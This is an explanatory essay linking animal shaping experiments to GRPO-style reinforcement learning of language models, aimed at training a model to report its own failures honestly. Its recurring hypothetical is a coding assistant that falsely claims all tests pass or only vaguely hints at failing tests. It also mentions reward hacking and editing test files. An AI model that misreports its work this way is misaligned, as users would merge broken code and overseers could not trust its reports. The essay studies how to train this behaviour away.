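# Feedback on a model's own near-misses as a way to train alignment

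## What does it mean to train a model on its own near-misses?

Shaping is a method of teaching an animal to do something it does not yet do. The trainer rewards existing behaviour that is a step toward the goal, waits until that behaviour becomes common, and then requires a little more. To teach a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, the trainer first gives it food for turning toward the spot, later only for moving closer, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* repeats the standard definition of shaping, "differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response". Reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely, and "differential" means that the trainer reinforces some attempts and not others. The psychologist B. F. Skinner first used the word "shaping" in an article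 called "How to Teach Animals", and zoo staff have since used the method for practical tasks such as drawing blood from grizzly bears.

Developers of large language models also train with rewards. Harvard Gazette's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* begins the prehistory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, with Skinner's work on conditioning. This connection raises the question of whether shaping would work on a model, and whether it could teach good conduct, such as honesty about failure. A developer who tried it would have to reward near-misses, which are outputs that come close to good but are still not good.

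A near-miss is an attempt that falls short of the target but comes closer than the learner's usual attempts, so whether an attempt counts depends on the learner. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) gives the example of a novice shooting free throws in basketball, whose variations in technique become more frequent when they bring the ball closer to the hoop. The same throws would be bad ones for a professional. On a slot machine, cherry–cherry–lemon looks almost like a win but doesn't help the player predict the next spin. In concept learning, a near-miss is instead a negative example that closely resembles a positive one. In *Lecture 15*, the computer scientist Patrick Winston shows blocks that would form an arch if the uprights supported the top.

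Some language model researchers already use "near-miss" in nearly the sense it has in shaping. *Recycling Failures* (2026) counts an attempt at a problem as a near-miss if it scores zero but most of the reasoning is correct and only the last few steps are wrong. That works for problems where one can identify the wrong step, but conduct is harder to grade.

Suppose a coding assistant tries to fix a bug and runs the project's tests, but two still fail. It should say plainly that they failed. It could falsely claim success ("Fixed, and all tests pass"), hint vaguely at trouble ("The fix is in, though some edge cases may need another look"), or give a full report that names both failing tests and the error behind them. If the assistant nearly always makes the false claim, the vague hint is a near-miss. The hint is still a poor answer, because a user in a hurry would read it and merge the broken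 code, and a suspicious reader could call it a subtler way of hiding the failure than the false claim. Anyone who rewards the hint is assuming that it will lead the assistant toward the full report, and it may not.

### From pretraining to reward

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. In reinforcement learning terms, this makes the model a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) treats the text so far as the situation and the choice of the next token as the action, whose only effect is to add that token to the text. After a failed test run, the coding assistant's policy might put 90% of its probability on some form of the false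 claim, 9% on a vague hint and 1% on a full report. The later stages of training change how the probability is divided among these responses.

The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, in which the model learns to reproduce given example outputs. Someone collects prompts x with good answers y, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

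where π(yₜ | …) is the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next in the example. The more probable the model makes each token of the good answer, the lower the loss. Sam Marks, who supervises alignment research projects, warns of a common slip at this point: on chat data the sum should run over the assistant's replies alone, since otherwise the model also learns to write the user's questions. To teach the coding assistant by SFT, a developer might write a few hundred exemplary reports of failed tests. The assistant's own false claims never enter the process. They become less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

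Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model generates several responses to a prompt, each response receives a numerical reward, and the weights are adjusted to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. The loop then repeats with the adjusted model. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during this training. For the coding assistant, it would consist of the edits, the test run and the closing message to the user.

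Training is on-policy when the current model generates the rollouts, as it does for each group of attempts in *Rewards as Labels* (2026). It is off-policy when the outputs come from another source or an older version of the model, as in SFT on human-written reports. SFT can also be on-policy if a developer fine-tunes the model on its own successful outputs. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* covers this case, among others.

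Clay and colleagues write the aim of the reward loop as maximising the average, over prompts and responses, of

r(x, y)/c − D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r is the reward, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after SFT. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. Penalizing divergence helps keep the model's language fluent and discourages reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward measure without doing what its designers intended. The penalty also makes the model's old habits harder to change, which is a drawback when one of those habits is making a false claim.

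### The advantage of an attempt

A reward means little by itself. A score of 0.4 is good news if the model usually gets 0 and bad news if it usually gets 0.9, so the common methods compare each attempt with a baseline, and the difference is the attempt's advantage. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, takes the baseline from the model's other tries at the same problem. It samples a group of G rollouts, scores each one, and computes

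Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G)/G,

the reward minus the group's mean. The update then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one, more strongly the larger the number. Some versions, among them the one in *SpeechGym* (2026), also divide by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their sign.

Suppose the coding assistant makes four attempts, three of which end in the false claim and one in the vague hint. A strict judge gives a score of 1 to a full report and 0 to anything else. A graded judge does the same, except that it gives the hint 0.4.

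| Closing message | Strict reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| False claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| False claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Vague hint | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.3 |

The strict judge gives all four attempts the same score, so each one's advantage over the group's mean is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Training with the graded judge makes the hint more likely.

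Later in training, a group might contain one false claim, two hints and one full report. The graded rewards are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, their mean is 0.45, and each hint has an advantage of −0.05. The judge still gives a hint 0.4, but the model's other attempts have improved, so training no longer reinforces the near-miss. GRPO's baseline thus does some of what an animal trainer does by raising the requirement, but only if the group includes a full report. If all four attempts are hints, each gets 0.4, all four advantages are zero, and the assistant can go on hinting indefinitely.

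Groups in which every attempt fails use computing time and teach the model nothing. *RLVP* (2026) gives nearly the same example, with four rollouts of one bug-fix task that all fail a hidden test. It adds a bonus for running the tests or making measurable progress, and a penalty for destructive commands or for editing the test files. *SpeechGym*, a training environment for voice agents, adds 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracts 0.1 for each failed one. In its worked example, four failed rollouts score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 instead of four zeros. Subtracting the mean of 0.125 leaves advantages of 0.175, −0.225, 0.075 and −0.025, so the update favours the rollout that got furthest. Both methods rely on things a program can count or detect, and it is harder for a program to detect whether a closing message has become a little more candid.

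Engineers call adding extra rewards of this kind reward shaping, which is easy to confuse with the shaping that animal trainers do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines reward shaping as adding an auxiliary term F to the original reward R, so that the model trains on R′ = R + F. The purpose is to give the model feedback during a task instead of only at the end. A designer can choose F before training and leave it unchanged, whereas a trainer who shapes an animal keeps changing the requirement as the animal improves.

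### A neuroscientist's list

The proposal to carry the animal trainer's craft over to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, comes from a forum post. On 17 December 2025 a neuroscientist who writes under the name foodforthought published *Alignment Fine-Tuning* on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The author had 20 years of experience in training rats and mice by operant conditioning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of its own actions, and wrote the post at the suggestion of the alignment researcher Alex Turner. It gives six lessons, in descending order of the author's enthusiasm:

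1. Train when young. Just-weaned rats pick up arbitrary discrimination tasks quickly and adult rats slowly, so alignment training might work best if it began very early in a model's training.
2. Mark the moment. A click or beep at the instant of the right action tells the animal which action earned the treat, and a human rater could likewise flag the segment where a response went right or wrong.
3. Teach a way out of error. After a wrong response, show the animal the right one and repeat the trial at once.
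4. Prevent under-generalization. A dog that learned to sit in a class at the park may not sit at home, so trainers vary everything about the setting that should not matter.
5. Prevent over-generalization. Trainers present the nearest similar cue in the same session and do not reward the old response to it.
6. Beware of extinction, the decline of a behaviour when the reward that kept it going stops.

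The author left shaping off the list and mentions "shaping sequences" only in the post's closing remarks, among several techniques omitted because they seemed already widely used or less promising. The author does not specify which reason applies to each technique.

The lesson on escaping error nonetheless comes close to training on near-misses. It suggests that a rater who rejects an output could pick a better one from the model's own top ten alternatives. As in shaping, the rationale is that if a good response is already among those ten, the network is closer to it than to an arbitrary response the rater might supply. A rater who rejected the coding assistant's false claim could pick the vague hint from that list, or the full report if the list contained one.

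The post contains no experiment on a model. The author claims no expertise in AI and asks for tests. In one, raters would find the point where the model's reasoning went wrong, choose a better continuation from its likely alternatives, and run the same prompt again before moving on. The first version of the post also mistakenly assumed that deployed models keep updating their weights in response to individual users. After readers objected that they generally do not, the author moved the thoughts on that scenario to the end of the list. The lessons are best read as hypotheses from someone who knows the animal side of the comparison well.

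### Which attempts, whose judgement, and when

Whoever trains the model has to choose whether it learns from its own current rollouts, stored outputs of an earlier version, or demonstrations that a person or another model wrote. A demonstration shows the coding assistant the full report at once, even if the assistant has almost never produced anything like it. The assistant's own vague hint is a worse message, but the assistant already writes such hints now and then.

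Training on near-misses also requires a judge. A program can check whether the tests failed, but a human or machine reader has to judge whether the closing message says so plainly, and that reader can make mistakes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) separates the ground-truth reward, which exactly defines the intended objective, from the proxy reward, which developers use because the intended objective is often hard to specify. Partial credit requires more of the proxy because the judge has to estimate how far each failure is from the goal, and an error in that estimate can make the wrong kind of failure more common.

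The timing of the judgement can also vary. It can apply to the specific sentence in which the assistant glosses over the failed tests, or it can be a single score for the whole rollout. It can come early or late in training, and at some point it stops.

These decisions affect one another. For example, human reviewers may need days to grade a batch of closing messages. If training continues in the meantime, the model will receive feedback on an older version's attempts instead of its own.

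## How do animal trainers build a new behaviour from approximations?

A trainer who wants a dog to catch a Frisbee in the air has to begin with something the dog already does, such as holding the disc in its mouth. The textbook chapter *More about shaping* calls this the dog's "entering behavior". If the trainer next tosses the disc, even from about a foot away, it will probably hit the dog on the nose and fall to the ground, and the dog will have done nothing the trainer can reward. The trainer needs an easier step first, perhaps having the dog take the disc from a hand at nose height and later from a hand held higher.

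The trainer first watches the animal to see how its behaviour varies, then sets a criterion for which attempts earn food, at a level that some of the animal's ordinary attempts already reach. Once the rewarded attempts have become common, slightly better ones turn up among them, and the trainer raises the criterion to match those. In its teaching notes, the University of Alberta advises moving on only after the animal has mastered the current approximation, and going back to an earlier one if its behaviour deteriorates.

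This method depends on variation in the animal's behaviour. A trainer can only reward what the animal does, so if a dog takes the disc the same way every time, the trainer has no better attempt to reward. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) study learning by reward as a process of variation and selection. Raising the criterion produces some of the variation the trainer needs, because animals vary their behaviour more when a response stops earning food.

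Selection requires the trainer to withhold food as well as give it. *A Model of Response-Reinforcer Contingency* (Scott, 1982) describes an experiment by Davis and Platt in which rats could push a hanging joystick in any direction. Each rat began with some directional bias, which grew no stronger when the experimenters rewarded pushes in every direction. When they rewarded only the pushes closest to a chosen direction, the rats' pushes quickly clustered around it.

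Scott's own experiments with the joystick varied how closely food depended on meeting the criterion. Let u be the chance of food after an attempt that meets the criterion, v the chance after one that doesn't, and w the share of attempts that meet it. The correlation between meeting the criterion and getting food is the phi coefficient,

φ = (u − v) √[w(1 − w) / q(1 − q)],

where q = uw + v(1 − w) is the share of all attempts that earn food. A trainer who feeds every good attempt and no bad one has a φ of 1. If 40% of attempts are good, and a careless trainer feeds 80% of those and 30% of the bad ones, φ is only about 0.49. Across three experiments, the higher φ was, the closer to the target the rats' pushes eventually settled. A trainer's mistakes about which attempts to reward therefore affect where the behaviour ends up as well as how long it takes to get there.

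### A rule for setting the criterion

Two trainers watching the same animal may set different criteria. In 1973 the psychologist John Platt introduced percentile schedules, which replace the trainer's judgement with a calculation from the learner's recent attempts. *Shaping in the 21st century* (Galbicka, 1994) recommended them for practical work because they make criteria consistent across trainers while still fitting the individual learner.

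The trainer chooses two numbers: m, the number of recent attempts to remember, and w, the share of attempts to reward. The trainer ranks the last m attempts from worst to best and rewards a new attempt only if it beats the one at rank

k = (m + 1)(1 − w).

The formula comes from counting the places where a new attempt could rank among m earlier ones. There are m + 1 of them: below the worst, between two neighbours, or above the best. If the learner's behaviour isn't changing and each attempt is independent of the last, the new attempt is equally likely to fall in any of them. Counting from the worst, there are m + 1 − k places above the attempt ranked k, so the chance of beating it is (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1). Setting that equal to w gives the formula. With m = 9 and w = 0.4, k is 10 × 0.6 = 6. Four of the ten places lie above the sixth-ranked attempt, so a learner who is making no progress still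 earns a reward 40% of the time.

Adams, Hurley and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives*, used this version of the rule to set walking goals in a randomised trial with 96 insufficiently active adults. Their worked example ranks one participant's daily steps over nine days:

1,250; 1,332; 3,136; 5,431; 5,552; **5,890**; 6,402; 7,301; 10,103.

The sixth number, rounded up to 5,900, is the next day's goal. If the participant then walks 6,000 steps and the oldest day, with 1,250 steps, drops out of the record, the sixth-ranked day becomes 6,000 and the goal rises. If the participant instead walks only 2,000 steps and the day with 6,402 drops out, the sixth-ranked day becomes 5,552 and the goal falls. The rule thus lowers the goal without a trainer having to decide when to do so, much as GRPO's baseline follows the average of a model's own attempts.

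Half the participants had a fixed goal of 10,000 steps instead. At first they increased their daily steps more, by 2,630 over their starting level compared with 2,149 for those with moving goals, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Over the following 110 days, daily steps fell by about 18 each day in the fixed-goal group and about 8 in the moving-goal group. By the end, the moving-goal group was walking roughly 1,030 more steps a day than the fixed-goal group.

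That result is useful, but it is weak evidence for shaping in particular. Both groups walked less at the end of the programme than at its start, so the moving goals slowed a decline but did not keep building the habit. Only about half of each group was paid for meeting their goals. The others were paid for taking part, so meeting a goal affected only the text message they received.

### Thirty rats and a target of twelve presses

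Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993), in *Response acquisition*, tested the rule on 30 rats, with food depending directly on the criterion. Each rat had two levers. It could press the left one as often as it liked, and pressing the right one ended the trial. The left presses in a trial made up a "run". At first the experimenters gave food after a third of trials regardless of run length, and most rats made short runs, averaging about three presses.

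The experimenters then set a target of 12 presses. They gave food only when a run came nearer to 12 than 67% of the runs on the same side of the target in the last 24 trials. A run of nine was therefore compared only with other short runs, and a run of 14 with other long ones. In the formula, m was the number of remembered runs on that side and w was 0.33. Early on, when all 24 remembered runs were too short, k was 25 × 0.67, or about 17. A rat that had been making runs of two, three and four presses could then earn food with a run of five.

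The average run grew to just over ten presses in about 20 sessions, and 29 of the 30 rats ended up making runs near the target. They would have got more food for less work by going back to pressing once on each side. The chance of food at the end of a trial was still about one in three, but longer runs took more time, so typical rats completed about half as many trials per minute and got food less often.

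The rats were responding to a local difference. On any given trial, a run a little closer to 12 than their recent ones earned food, and an ordinary one did not. Galbicka and colleagues write that "prosperity remains ever around the corner, yet never appears." They suggest that runs settled slightly below 12 because longer runs take more effort and delay the food.

Two rats departed from the pattern. One reached runs of about 12 after ten sessions, then drifted back almost to its starting level, where food came faster. The other made almost only single-press runs for about 15 sessions before its runs began to lengthen. Its problem seems to have been a lack of variation, and data from the rest of the group partly support this explanation. Among the 26 rats that were reliably making runs of at least half the target within 30 sessions, those with more variable runs beforehand tended to reach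 that point sooner (the correlation between variability and time taken was −0.51).

The more variable rats took longer, though, to meet the strictest standard for fine-tuning, which required a rat to hold 75% of the target for 50 blocks of 20 trials. Only nine rats met that standard, so the reversal may not mean much. Variation may help a learner find a better response but then make it harder to repeat that response precisely.

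A larger memory size, m, gives a more exact ranking but includes attempts the learner has outgrown, which keeps the criterion lower. With a short memory, the criterion follows changes quickly but also fluctuates by chance. Galbicka and colleagues chose 24 trials, so the memory's contents were fully replaced about four times in a session. When researchers applied percentile schedules to how long four school pupils stayed on task, a relatively long memory of 20 observations worked best. A result from four pupils is not conclusive, and a behaviour that changes faster than attention in class could well need a shorter memory.

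### How far and how fast to move

In a percentile schedule, the learner's behaviour determines the size of each step. Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues (1980), in *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, tested what happens when the trainer sets it instead. They rewarded pigeons for pecking at particular places along a ten-inch-wide area and moved the rewarded place back and forth. They varied the size of each move from half an inch to three inches and the number of rewards between moves from 25 to 400.

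Every step size worked, and larger steps moved the birds' pecking further. Moving on after 25 rewards was about as effective as waiting for 400. A trainer who moves the rewarded place nine inches in half-inch steps, with 400 rewards at each, gives out 7,200 rewards. Covering the same distance in three-inch steps, with 25 rewards at each, takes 75. Eckerman and colleagues concluded that quick, fairly large steps are the most efficient way to shape where a bird pecks, though most advice to trainers is more cautious.

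Large steps were probably safe in this experiment because the pigeons already pecked and only had to change where. Pecking three inches to the left takes the same skill as pecking in the middle, whereas a dog that has only held a Frisbee needs new skills to catch one. The experiment doesn't show how large a step is safe when the animal must learn new skills.

### Staying too long and moving too soon

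Trainers warn against rewarding one approximation for so long that it becomes fixed. Aubrey Daniels International's *You Get What You Pay For* describes students who make good progress teaching a pigeon to peck a key, then get stuck partway. The usual explanation is that each further reward makes the halfway response more dominant, until the bird hardly does anything else and the student has nothing better to reward. San Diego State University's *The Basic Elements of Shaping*, a text for sports coaches, says that part of the skill is knowing how long to reinforce each approximation.

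The experiments give this warning less support than its popularity suggests. Eckerman's pigeons were not much harder to move after 400 rewards than after 25, as they should have been if rewarding a response for a long time were enough to fix it. Davis and Platt's rats did not become set in their first habits either when every push earned food. The strongest evidence for the warning is the rat that made single-press runs for 15 sessions, but it is one animal in 30, and it did eventually change. A halfway response might stick more firmly when the next step is a different kind of action instead of the same action in a new place. That idea is trainers' lore, which is plausible but largely untested. The better-supported objection to staying too long is that it wastes time and rewards.

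The second error is to raise the criterion so fast that the learner stops earning rewards and gives up. In *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025) used simulated learners to work out how this can happen. The learner had to perform a sequence of actions, and a simulated teacher decided how many correct actions were enough for a reward. The simplest teacher raised that number by one whenever the learner's success rate passed a threshold, and never lowered it.

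Suppose the learner has mastered five actions and the teacher now requires six. The learner performs the first five correctly, gets the sixth wrong and receives no reward. Repeated failures lower the value it attaches to the fifth action, then the fourth, and so on back toward the start. If it finds the sixth action soon enough, the rewards return and restore those values. Otherwise it loses the five actions it had already learned. In the simulations, this happened when an untrained learner had less than about a 15% chance of getting each new action right. Training without shaping didn't solve the problem, because at 15% per action a learner would get a sequence of five right by chance only about once in 13,000 tries.

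Tong and colleagues then used a planning algorithm to search for a nearly optimal teacher. The teacher it found repeatedly returned to easier levels before moving up again. They condensed its strategy into a simple rule that raises the level when success is high, keeps it the same when success is lower but still improving, and lowers it when success starts to fall. This teacher also trained simulated agents to follow broken, winding odour trails, a task on which agents without easier levels never earned a reward. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived a similar failure mathematically, showing that a learner without easier stages can settle into "quitting" when rewards are rare and effort is penalised.

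Stepping back is well supported in simulation and familiar in the laboratory. Tong and colleagues note that trainers teaching mice to run down a virtual corridor frequently have to return them to an earlier stage when the mice become confused. But they had not yet tried their teacher on live animals, and the 15% threshold comes from simulated learners, so it would be a mistake to use it as a rule for dogs.

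A percentile schedule guards against the second error by setting the criterion within the range of the learner's recent attempts and keeping the share of rewarded attempts roughly constant. But it cannot create differences among those attempts. When the runs stored by Galbicka and colleagues' program were all the same length and the rat's next run matched them, the program gave food at random a third of the time, whereas GRPO would give identical attempts an advantage of zero. The food could keep the rat pressing, but it gave no information about which way to change.

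## How can reward build a behaviour that a model almost never shows?

A trainer who feeds a rat for the longer of its short runs is using differences between failures, which pass-or-fail reward ignores. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight attempts by a language model at one hard problem. Four attempts hit the 8,192-token limit without running any code, and a fifth ended after one failed try at running code. The other three ran code in all eight permitted turns and arrived at a definite algorithm, though it tracked the wrong information. A human marker might give those three some credit, but a pass-or-fail judge gives all eight attempts a zero. Every attempt therefore has an advantage of zero, and GRPO doesn't change the model.

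Sampling more attempts at the same prompt is an expensive cure. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, studied the average update that a prompt would produce over unlimited attempts. They proved that its size is at most

6 L c σ^(2/3),

where L is the length of the output, c measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If nearly all of the model's attempts earn the same low score, σ is close to zero and so is the update. Razin and colleagues warn that this can happen when developers try to reverse something the model already does, which is what alignment training often has to do. Their experiments used GPT-2 and T5, which are small and old models. In three of seven collections of language tasks, many prompts produced almost no variation in reward,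 and reinforcement learning fell further behind SFT where such prompts were more common.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no successful attempt and relative performance. A weaker model also fails more often, so the correlation can't show how much of the lower performance came from the groups wasted on those problems.

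*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists methods that replace these groups with more informative ones, derive an advantage from the model's uncertainty about each token, or have a model repair the failed attempts. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. Training on a group of eight failures then lowers the probability of all eight, which on average makes a success slightly more likely next time. But every failure gets the same penalty. If a coding assistant makes a false claim in seven attempts and gives a vague hint in the eighth, this method discourages the hint as strongly as each false claim.

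### A key, a hammer and a broken lock

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a rare success has to occur before training can build on it, using a puzzle world where the researchers could set the rarity. An agent has to leave a room whose exit is behind one or more obstacles, such as a locked chest, with two tools beside each. In the normal world, the key opens the chest four times in five and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure produces the message "nothing", so an agent whose key has failed can't tell whether it was unlucky or is in the changed world.

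If a lock has changed with probability v, then after k failures of the key an ideal player believes that it has changed with probability

π(k) = v / [v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ].

With v at 5%, this belief is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the agent has one try left, the key wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is better once π exceeds about 0.44. The ideal player therefore tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

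The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player who switched to the hammer with probability π(k). The models copied this hedging closely, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. GRPO, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time, then made them more decisive. It lowered the hammer's probability to 10% after one failure, when the key is still the better choice, and raised it to 77% after two.

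The hammer was a common choice in those games. To make it rare, the researchers replaced most of them with games by a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which is too late to matter. Across seven settings, the hammer's frequency in decisions after two failures ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000. Each setting had 30 training runs of 102,400 attempts.

At the most frequent setting, 21 of the 30 runs learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of the 90 runs did, and training cut the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half. The key usually opens the chest, so using it kept earning rewards. A coding assistant could have the same problem, because "All tests pass" is the right message whenever the tests do pass, and rewarding it then may make the assistant more likely to say it when they don't.

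The results were nearly all-or-nothing. Each run tested nine pairs of obstacle and tool. In 138 of the 210 runs the model learned to switch tools on none of them, in 53 it learned to switch on all nine, and in only 19 on some. In one run the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule to try the other tool when the usual one fails, though Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not examine the model's internals to check this. It would be good for alignment if models that learned candour about failed tests also became candid about other failures. But the nine pairs share one pattern by design, and situations that call for honesty are much less alike.

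### Counting the groups that contain a success

The expected number of successful groups in a run predicted how likely the run was to take off. If one attempt has a chance q of switching at the right moment and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Summing this probability over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers could calculate from the base model before training. Across 400 runs, the chance of take-off was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

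The coding assistant writes a full report in 1% of its attempts. Under a strict judge, a group of eight contains a full report with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. Reaching 35 successful groups would take about 450 groups, or some 3,600 attempts. Dividing the same attempts into larger groups gives fewer successful ones:

| Attempts per group | Number of groups | Chance of a success in each | Expected successful groups |
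|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 906 | 3.9% | 36 |
| 8 | 453 | 7.7% | 35 |
| 64 | 57 | 47% | 27 |
| 256 | 14 | 92% | 13 |

A second success in a group adds little, because the first already makes the group favour the new behaviour. The puzzle runs support this. With 102,400 attempts at the most frequent setting, 9 of 10 runs learned the behaviour with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. When the runs with groups of 256 used each problem eight times instead of once, all 10 learned it. Each repeat of a problem counts as a new group, and among runs with the same number of groups, those with fewer problems and more repetition did somewhat better.

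The count also explains the 90 failures. When the researchers gave the 1-in-232 setting four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs took off, close to the predicted 15.1. A switch ten times rarer than that would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of taking off. One long run took off for 9 of 10 base models, but splitting the same budget into eight fresh starts produced a take-off for only 3 of 10.

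The figure of 35 applies to models of at most 85 million parameters in this world, and it depended on the training recipe. Strongly penalising movement away from the base model raised it by about half, as did dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation. A lower learning rate could double or triple it. The researchers also tried OLMo-3-7B, an openly available language model, but they couldn't train it because it won only 60% of ordinary games. Most of its losses came from invalid commands. Nobody knows whether 450 groups would teach a coding assistant to report failed tests.

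Counting successful groups is more likely to carry over than the figure of 35, since it predicted take-off better than counting attempts or problems under all 13 recipes. The rarer the behaviour, the more groups it takes to reach that figure. If the assistant wrote a full report once in 10,000 attempts, 35 successful groups of eight would take about 44,000 groups.

### Making success more common

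Developers can make a rare success more common by adding part of the solution to the prompt. The model answers with this help, and the update then makes its successful answers more likely when it sees the original prompt alone. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, call this enrichment. For the coding assistant, the help could be an extra instruction to name every failing test.

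Enrichment also changes what the training rewards. The update for an answer x follows the gradient of log π(x), which equals ∇π(x)/π(x). When the model works unaided, x turns up with probability π(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves R(x)∇π(x) on average. With help, x turns up with a different probability q(x), and the average contribution becomes

[q(x)/π(x)] R(x) ∇π(x).

The effective reward is therefore R multiplied by q/π. Kim and Barke give an example with two correct answers, which the unaided model produces 1% and 4% of the time. With help, it produces them 10% and 2% of the time. Both answers have a nominal reward of 1, but their effective rewards are 10 and 0.5.

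This distortion is useful if the help favours good answers that the model rarely finds, and harmful if it favours mediocre ones. In a small simulation, the best answers earned 1 and mediocre ones earned 0.5. The help made the mediocre answers 4.3 times as common and the best ones less than half as common, so the effective reward was 2.15 for mediocre answers and 0.46 for the best. Training with this distortion settled on the mediocre answers, while training without it eventually found the best ones. An instruction such as "be careful not to overclaim" could likewise lead the coding assistant to settle on mediocre answers if the instruction mostly produced vague hints.

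A developer can in principle undo the distortion by multiplying each update by π/q, but this ratio is a product over every token and can become too large for the computer to handle reliably. Kim and Barke limit it by generating a batch of answers in parallel. They occasionally copy the partial answers with high ratios, drop some with low ones, and even out the answers' weights.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 500 mathematics problems that it solved about 2% of the time. Unaided training led for roughly the first 250 of 500 updates, then fell behind both versions of training with partial solutions. By the end, when each model had many tries per problem, the unaided model solved fewer held-out problems than the untrained one, while the two aided models solved more. Kim and Barke attribute this to unaided training repeatedly reinforcing a few successes on a few problems.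 The corrected version's lead over unaided training was statistically significant with many tries per problem, but with a single try it could be chance (95% interval −0.21 to +1.12 percentage points).

Uncorrected enrichment is similar to SFT. Kim and Barke show that, with pass-or-fail reward and no baseline, its average update points in the same direction as SFT on the model's successful aided answers. Razin and colleagues found that a little ordinary SFT can serve the same purpose as enrichment. On some of their tasks, reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them.

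The help can also be the final answer. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) show the model the correct answer to a problem, have it write reasoning that leads to that answer, and use this reasoning as a successful attempt. The reasoning is in the model's own style, so it is more probable under the current policy than an expert's solution. It also worked better than expert solutions on hard mathematics problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead uses a curriculum to bring hard problems within the model's reach, so that a group of attempts can contain both successes and failures.

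### Paying for near-misses

Partial credit for failed attempts makes GRPO more like a percentile schedule. Both judge an attempt against the learner's other attempts, but a percentile schedule can always rank failures, because a run of five lever presses is closer to the target of 12 than a run of three. GRPO can rank failures only if the reward scores some of them higher than others.

Partial credit can also earn the same advantage as full credit when GRPO divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that under pass-or-fail reward, a success has an advantage of √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁻ and n⁺ are the numbers of failures and successes in the group. One success among eight attempts gets √7, or about 2.65. Suppose instead that the group contains seven false claims worth 0 and one vague hint worth 0.4. The hint is 0.35 above the mean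 and the standard deviation is about 0.132, so its advantage is also 2.65, the same as a full report would have got in its place. If one of the false claims becomes a full report, the hint's advantage drops to about 0.67.

A simple model shows the effects and limits of partial credit. Each kind of closing message has one adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The average push on a score is p(r − V), where p is the message's probability, r is its reward and V is the average reward over all messages. With the assistant's starting probabilities, V is 0.01 under the strict judge and 0.046 under the graded one.

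| Message | Probability | Push from strict judge | Push from graded judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 0.90 | −0.009 | −0.041 |
| Vague hint | 0.09 | −0.001 | +0.032 |
| Full report | 0.01 | +0.010 | +0.010 |

Partial credit makes hints more common and false claims less common, but it does not directly make the full report more common. Rewarding hints is useful only if the effect spills over to the full report, which requires the messages to have something in common. A rat that has learned to make runs of five sometimes makes a run of six, and a model that has learned to admit to some trouble may become more likely to name it. In a real network the messages share weights, so spillover is possible, but experiments are needed to show whether it makes the full report more or less likely.

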